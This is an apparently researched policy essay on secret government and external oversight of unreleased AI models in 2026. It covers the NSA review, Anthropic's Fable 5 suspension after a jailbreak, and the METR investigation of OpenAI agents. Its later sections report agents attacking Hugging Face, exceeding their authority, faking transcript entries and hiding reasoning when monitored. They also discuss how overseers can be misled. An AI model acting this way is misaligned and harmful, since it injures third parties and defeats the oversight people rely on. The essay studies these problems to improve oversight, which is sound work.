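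The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). If "all" includes models that a company never plans to release, the NSA wants more access than the order offers.

### Rules that companies could read but not copy

On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). On August 4, officials went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told them it would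 stay private.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who said that companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document and had to rely on memory. Nolan reports that the framework applied to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define those capabilities or risks. One of Axios's sources summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models, such as the one at Hugging Face.

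The order classifies the NSA's tests and threshold, but not the framework, which the White House chose not to release. The appeals panel that has overruled many decisions to keep documents classified cannot review that choice, because nobody has claimed that the framework is classified.

### Reasons for secrecy

The government has a strong case for hiding the tests themselves. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. The tests could also reveal which computer systems the NSA knows how to break into. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect. The pause came amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's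 report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. CAISI could still test models and share its findings inside the government.

The case for hiding the framework is much weaker. A White House official told Axios only that the government was not going to "broadcast" every unclassified document. Semafor asked for the reasons and got no reply. It also reported that officials planned a public event to promote the framework later in August. Such an event would serve almost entirely to make the review seem legitimate, since the public would learn that it existed but not what it required.

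Critics of the secrecy mostly accept that some details should stay hidden. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) grants that a security review before release is reasonable and compares it with export controls. For decades the government has published the technical limits that bring a product under those controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy argues that the government could likewise publish the kinds of capability that trigger an AI review, the possible outcomes and the number of models reviewed each year, and send Congress an unclassified summary.

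This seems right, though a good public threshold would be harder to write for AI than for encryption. The obvious candidate is the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure in advance. But De Mooy acknowledges that developers can stay just below such a limit, or make a model much more capable after training with little extra computing. Still, the difficulty of choosing a threshold doesn't justify hiding the deadlines or any right of appeal in the framework.

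The secrecy could also undermine the review. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller developers also complained that if customers come to prefer government-approved models, developers that have never seen the rules will be at a disadvantage to competitors that helped edit them.

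### Letters and a lawsuit

Members of both parties objected, though to different things. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the order to CAISI. He accepted the NSA's role but asked that CAISI be able to publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI had warned American businesses about insecure models in its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI, which the government now calls CAISSI, still publishes some work. In November it asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. Publishing methods is useful, but it does not disclose what the tests found.

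On August 3, five Democratic senators sent the administration nine questions in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026). They asked what standards officials use to restrict a model, what legal authority they have, which agencies and officials make the decisions, whether independent experts can take part and how a company can appeal. The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and argued that a proper review needs a statute.

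One of the five was Warner, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, whom the NSA's director had briefed on Mythos that spring. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) issued its own release about the letter. Even with his committee post and the briefing, Warner was still asking two months after the order who was in charge of the reviews. He had evidently learned about one model from the briefing, but not much about how the government would decide what to do with the next one.

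In September a coalition of 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. In a letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework. It also asked that policymakers get "full access" while Congress writes its own rules.

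By early December there was no public sign that any congressional committee had seen the framework, though one may have seen it in a closed session. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA and could demand its records on the reviews, by subpoena if necessary. But the President's party controls both committees and would have to agree to confront the White House. According to De Mooy, a bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees, but only after it received a report of a serious AI incident.

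The public had even less success. In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the review. It sued Cairncross's office and three other agencies on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that the first response was 132 pages, almost all blacked out. In the autumn, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides had reached an agreement later in September, but that Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents.

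### What the NSA reportedly does with its access

The review had more force than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. It also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime and could not say why officials kept it hidden.

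The clearest example comes from the companies' own research. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear was that China might steal the work and finish it. The NSA then publicly urged organizations to move to stronger encryption, sooner than the companies had expected.

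This is the best evidence so far that confidential review of secret AI work can do some good. Officials learned about a danger months before the public did, acted on it and issued a warning. VandeHei calls it "smart, proactive thinking". But the officials knew about the research because the companies told them, and a company that wanted to continue could have said nothing. It is also unclear whether all the companies paused.

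The report does not name the models the administration rejected or give reasons for the decisions, so outsiders cannot judge whether officials were preventing harm, favoring some companies, or both. Rejecting a model for release also does not by itself stop its developer from using it internally.

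## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models and the question of state control

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released. The episode shows how much power the government already has over a developer, which is relevant to the serious objection that officials cleared to see secret models may end up controlling them. It is little evidence of whether confidential reviewers can discover hidden problems, because outside researchers had already used one of the models and found the flaw that worried officials.

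### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organizations working on cyber defense.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who was testing Fable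 5 about once a minute that evening, recorded losing access at 9:59 (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

The government was worried about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had used to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the technique revealed nothing special about Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, according to the Miami Herald.

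The Commerce Department backed down in stages. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment covers the old safeguards too, as Anthropic's wording suggests, the original order is harder to justify.

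Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. In return, the company had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the specific terms remained undisclosed in mid-July. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, without setting criteria or promising Anthropic a hearing or an appeal.

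### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company needs a license for a particular export. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The order was the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

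The letter cited two legal grounds: a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep American products from foreign military intelligence services. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the regulation concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, but that Lutnick applied it to foreigners everywhere.

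A more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to their home country. But an Indian engineer in Ohio who asks Fable 5 to check some code receives only the model's reply, not its weights. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over remote access.

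The department's best answer is probably that a foreign laboratory could distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. People can also reconstruct some of a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The legal argument for restrictions is stronger when applied to Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights. The government could therefore have a better claim to restrict some work inside a company than the public's use of a chatbot.

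The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16. Two days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what technical evaluations supported the order, whether other models had the same capability, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard.

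At a House hearing described by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He acknowledged that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review.

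The government had a reasonable case for acting before it investigated. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards. An official who had just heard about a jailbreak might not have known whether it unlocked all of these abilities or only a few harmless ones. That could justify stopping access for a few days while CAISI checked, but it doesn't explain why the government gave Anthropic so little evidence, or why the public version stayed offline for 18 days if much weaker models could do the same things.

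### OpenAI asks for permission

OpenAI, which was about to release GPT-5.6, took a more cooperative approach. Its staff had been working with the administration on the launch since before the Anthropic order, and officials had already been able to preview the model's abilities. Two White House offices then asked the company to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

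On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI described the limit as voluntary but objected to making it permanent. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argues that such a process keeps the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

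A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, which is some evidence that they were responding to what the models could do rather than just punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI negotiated a delay before its launch, while Anthropic had to shut down a product people were already using. Part of the reason for this difference may be that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, an account that Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, attributes to Politico.

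Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the emerging arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. OpenAI was waiting for the government's permission less than four weeks after the June 2 order disclaimed mandatory licensing.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

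Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over who decides how the military uses AI. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for classified work after 18 months of vetting. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

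On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat the same product as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

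The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a slim record, with the government's whole rationale contained in a four-page memo. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

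A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that he took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might stop working during a military operation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

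### How access might lead to control

The argument that confidential access leads to state control is that it gives officials leverage. A government reviewer learns what a company's secret models can do and when it plans to release them. If the law leaves officials free to decide how to respond, they can use that knowledge to delay a model, or hint that they might, and ask for something in return. Because the review is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked for a better safeguard or a political favor.

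The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives two examples of what could go wrong. An administration could secretly let the Republican National Committee use the newest models before an election as a "trusted partner" while refusing the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. The think tank presents both examples as hypothetical and accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

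GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that access gives officials useful knowledge. They previewed the model, judged it comparable to Mythos and asked for a limited launch. The Anthropic order is much weaker evidence, because the critical information came from Amazon's researchers and concerned a model already on sale. In the Pentagon dispute, long experience with Claude did not make the government confident that it understood the model. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government's lawyers told Lin that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would hardware.

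But officials did not need to know much about a model to have leverage over its developer. At the appeals hearing, the two judges who later ruled for the Pentagon suggested that Claude's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic could justify treating the company as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An agency can therefore use its ignorance of a model as a reason to restrict it. More access might even protect a developer if it gave officials evidence that a particular fear was unfounded, as CAISI's tests of Fable 5 may have done.

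The episode also suggests that government control over AI models can lead to greater access to them. After the suspension, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. It had already worked with those testers for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway. But Kessler was open about the pressure on other companies. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he told the House committee that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the June order.

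This leverage had limits, since Anthropic never accepted the Pentagon's terms even though it risked losing a lot of business. A company with other customers and good lawyers can resist for months, though a smaller developer might not survive that long.

Relatively little about the June suspension stayed secret. Customers noticed within hours that Fable 5 had stopped working, Anthropic explained why, and the letter leaked in four days. Only the exact bargain that ended the suspension remained hidden. A purely internal model would have no customers to notice. If officials asked a company to stop using such a model, or to let an agency use it, the public might find out only if somebody involved disclosed the request. The administration's request that companies pause their codebreaking research, for example, stayed out of the news for months. A company also has a reason to keep quiet about such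 pressure if it expects to need approval for its next model.

### The case for state control

Some people would welcome more government control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would and should take a leading role in building superintelligence. He thought private companies could not protect the technology from Chinese spies, and that nobody should want a chief executive to hold so much power. He placed more trust in a military chain of command and in constitutional checks that had lasted two centuries.

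Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Pentagon case, makes a narrower argument. In a statement from the institute, he agrees that courts should be able to review national security decisions, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. His objection is persuasive for weapons and battlefield decisions, since voters can remove a President but not Anthropic's management. It doesn't justify cutting off a company's unrelated business, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

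Aschenbrenner's case is strongest if the usual checks on government still work. Forethought's warning about AI-enabled coups is partly that those checks might fail. If they do, moving control from a company executive to the President only changes who could abuse it. A secret review run entirely by the President's appointees offers little protection against abuse by the President.

### What could limit the leverage

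The simplest reply to the argument about access is that governments can coerce developers without it. Hegseth's threats and Lutnick's letter relied on military purchasing and export controls, powers the government would have even if no official had ever seen an unreleased model. Refusing to create a cleared oversight body would therefore not keep developers free of state control. Still, officials could learn through a confidential review about models they would otherwise not know existed, which would give them more opportunities to use those powers.

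A better answer is to limit what officials may do with the information. The Center for American Progress proposes a statute that would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe deployments if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a law could require officials to give the company written evidence, and it could make the restriction expire unless they renewed it.

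Court review would help most if it were fast. A customer sued over the Fable order on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew it. In the Pentagon dispute, Lin temporarily blocked some of the government's actions early in the case, but the appeals court refused a similar request in April and did not rule until late September. Judges may also defer heavily to officials on national security, as Katsas did. An override by Congress would be even harder to use, because under the *Chadha* decision the President could veto it.

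Cleared legislators could examine an order before a court reviewed it. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick suggested a classified roundtable if he could not answer in public. With a right to the evidence, they could have compared the Amazon report with CAISI's tests and asked why other models with the same capabilities stayed online. They could also have read the promises Anthropic made to get its models back. Instead, they had to ask Lutnick to answer by June 26, the day he began loosening the controls.

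## How developers shape what confidential overseers learn

An outsider who reviews a secret AI project rarely sees all of it. The developer decides which models to mention, which version to show, how long the tests may last, which records and staff the reviewer can reach, and often who may edit the report. None of these choices requires lying, and some have good reasons, but together they can leave an overseer with an accurate account of a small and unrepresentative part of the project.

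### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. This outside review was unusually well documented, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms frankly.

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the software behind the agents' message board on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. These limits are sensible for studying one attack, but they excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two sides also agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether the incident was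 part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI described only as a "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. That was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from running the model to test how it would behave in a similar situation. OpenAI also redacted some of what the investigators wrote about how it had trained and used the model.

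METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Even with such access, an outsider usually has to rely on the company to say which of its models is the most capable.

The investigators' first visit to OpenAI lasted two days. The company gave them about 285 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check this larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the main message board.

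The investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the work. If the investigation had lasted only two days, they might have missed the most important organizer.

METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but could not search the company's systems directly. The material was far too long to read in full, so METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyze it. The same model had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was describing, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule that out. A cleared oversight body would do better to analyze a developer's logs with a model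 that the developer did not make.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. It also commented on the report's tone and emphasis, and METR made changes in response. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what was disclosed in the report. This statement is a useful safeguard because an evaluator who could not honestly make it would have to leave it out. OpenAI also wrote a separate report, which the investigators did not see before publication.

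METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models but took no payment. Even so, it acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

In a September letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigation, citing a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms. He also described nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, which outside researchers had found on an abandoned German website (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The posts were on the public internet, but if they had been on an internal system, only people OpenAI let in could have found them.

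METR wants a thorough investigation to include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data, according to The Decoder. Deep access can reveal gaps that a company has missed, as METR showed in October 2026 when it reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### Two models out of ten

An overseer's chance of finding a fault depends on who chooses the models it tests. Suppose a developer has ten internal models, one of which has a serious fault, such as a tendency to disable its monitors. The overseer has time to test two and will find the fault if it tests the faulty model.

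If the developer knows about the fault and picks the two models itself, it can show two sound ones, and the overseer has no chance of finding the problem. If the overseer draws two at random, the chance that the faulty model is one of them is 2/10, or one in five. (The chance of missing it is 9/10 on the first draw and 8/9 on the second, which multiply to 8/10.)

Randomly checking two of the ten models gives only a one-in-five chance of catching a single faulty one, but it makes a clean result informative. If the overseer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that one model is faulty and a 50 percent chance that none is, finding no fault in the two models lowers the probability of a fault to about 44 percent. If a developer that would always hide a fault chose the two models instead, the probability would stay at 50 percent, because the overseer would see a clean result whether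 or not there was a fault. Repeated checks help more, since a new random draw every quarter would have about a 59 percent chance of catching a fault that lasted all year.

A developer that doesn't know about the fault cannot deliberately hide it. If its choice is unrelated to the fault, the two models it picks are as likely to include the faulty one as two drawn at random. But developers may prefer to show polished models near release, and the worst problems may be in experimental ones. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as a research prototype it had never intended to release.

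The calculation also assumes that the overseer has a complete list of models. If the developer lists nine models and leaves out the faulty one, no random draw from the list will find it. The overseer could check the list against records of computing use, since a model that does a lot of work needs a lot of chips.

### Auditors that the companies hire

The Trump administration has relied on companies to arrange their own outside review. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and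 an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so an auditor could in principle examine a model the company never releases.

On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

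Each company therefore selects its own auditor and presumably pays for the work. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord creates no legal duty to show the findings to anyone else. American public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but investors can read those auditors' opinions and a regulator inspects their work. Under the accord, a company that disliked a critical report could hire a more lenient auditor the next year without the public knowing why.

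Directors could still learn from the audits about problems that managers had played down, as the Navy's managers did with the A-12 aircraft. Trump called the accord morally binding but said that AI companies should police themselves. He also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That board could become a real cleared oversight body if it had the right to read the audits and question the auditors.

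### What OpenAI told Congress

On August 10, Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui and 27 colleagues asked OpenAI to publish the logs of the Hugging Face incident and answer 23 questions, but their letter was not backed by a subpoena (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). State attorneys general had more leverage. On August 4, they had asked OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken laws that many of them enforce (State attorneys general, 2026).

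OpenAI replied on August 31, telling Casar and Matsui that it was building systems to shut down misbehaving AI automatically (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). It also referred them to published material, including its own account and METR's. Casar called the reply insufficient and listed what was missing in a follow-up letter, also released by his office (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

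| What the members asked for | What they received, according to Casar |
|---|---|
| Public release of the logs | References to published reports, but no logs |
| How often models had reached the internet without permission | A mention of earlier activity in May and June, but no count |
| The agents' instructions and scoring incentives | Descriptions in published reports, but not the text |
| Earlier tests in which monitoring was disconnected | No answer |
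| How often internal models had exceeded their authority in the past year, and how many cases OpenAI disclosed | No answer |
| Whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency | No agency named |

This is a critic's list, and the published reports did answer some of the members' other questions, such as when the attack began and how OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI also had a fair reason not to publish raw logs, since others could use them to repeat the attack. That reason would not apply to a cleared body reading the logs in private, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI could not give a count of earlier incidents.

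The missing counts matter most because they would show whether July was unusual. METR's investigation had not covered that question either, so neither the invited experts nor the legislators got an answer. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". Rep. Casar's office wrote in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that Anthropic also failed to tell members how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized limits.

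### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons for some limits. Every outsider who can see a model's weights or training methods is another person a competitor or foreign spy could target. Long excerpts of a model's reasoning might help a competitor imitate it, and METR says OpenAI capped them to protect intellectual property. An investigation also takes time from the engineers who are trying to fix the problem.

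Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the commercial risk. A developer could tell regulators immediately how its internal models relate to its public ones, and publish the information after a short delay. It could also report its computing use as a proportion instead of an exact amount. They concede that confidentiality cannot remove the risk that what overseers see will alarm them. This is a disadvantage for the developer, but finding causes for alarm is much of the purpose of oversight.

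The risk of theft is a good reason to make overseers work on secure computers and to stop them from taking files away, but a much weaker reason to let the developer choose which files they may open.

### Remedies and how companies could evade them

A duty to inform overseers, with penalties for breaking it, would make it risky for a developer to leave a model off the list. OpenAI itself asked Congress in September to require independent assessments and incident reports (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A company could still read the rule narrowly, for example by counting ten versions as one model or describing an escape as a failed test. It also cannot report what it doesn't know, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports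 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Direct access to records would let overseers run their own searches, as Dutch inspectors can in the intelligence agencies' systems. Employees who expected this might write less down. AI models can also falsify the records. METR estimated that more than 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed contained entries that agents had deliberately faked, although the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. Overseers would therefore need logs that neither the company nor its models could alter. They would also need their own computers so that the company could not search their work, as the CIA did when it searched the drive that Senate investigators used on its network.

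Resident inspectors, stationed at AI companies as they are at nuclear plants, could notice problems in time to act. According to Casar's follow-up letter, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the company let its tests continue after each alert. An inspector who saw those alerts could have asked why before the attack on Hugging Face began. METR's investigators arrived on July 29 and could only reconstruct what had happened. A company could get around an inspector by holding important meetings elsewhere or running a model in a rented data center. Inspectors who spend years beside the same engineers may also come to share their assumptions, so they would need to rotate between companies.

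Random checks make it harder for a company to prepare a good impression, provided it gets little notice. With a few days' warning, it could fix or retire a faulty model before the test. The model may also behave better when it detects a test. Blumenthal noted in his letter that OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra "less monitorable" and disclosed signs that the model hid its reasoning when it knew it was being watched. Overseers should therefore check random samples of a model's ordinary work as well as test it directly.

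Employees can report things that appear in no log. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October letter in which 20 House Democrats, citing the *New York Times*, gave this account. The members had asked OpenAI in August whether anyone had warned the company, but its reply did not mention these warnings.

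The October letter also concerned three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the three outsiders who had investigated the July attack. OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

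When employees and their company disagree, outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Employees could use a protected channel to report a company's secrets to a cleared body without leaking them, and the body could investigate if the company then punished them. Even with legal protections like those in California's SB 53, a company could still find another pretext for firing someone, or divide a sensitive project among so many teams that few employees know enough to report it.

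## Legislators, officials, judges or experts as overseers

A developer's records are of little use to an overseer who can't interpret them, or who could lose their job for reporting what they show. The members of a cleared oversight body could be legislators, executive branch officials, judges or outside experts. In the United States, the four compare roughly like this:

| Overseer | Independence | Technical skill | Democratic authority | Speed | Risk of leaks |
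|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Good when the President's party doesn't control the committee | Low without expert staff | High, since voters elect them | Slow, except for informal pressure | Moderate, rising with the number of members and aides |
| Officials | Weak if the President can dismiss them | High in a few agencies | Indirect, through the President | Fast | Moderate, because agencies share information |
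| Judges | High, since they serve for life | Low | Low | Days for an application, months for a lawsuit | Low |
| Experts | Good from politicians, weaker from developers | High | None of their own | Days or weeks once they have access | Moderate, because they may later join a competitor |

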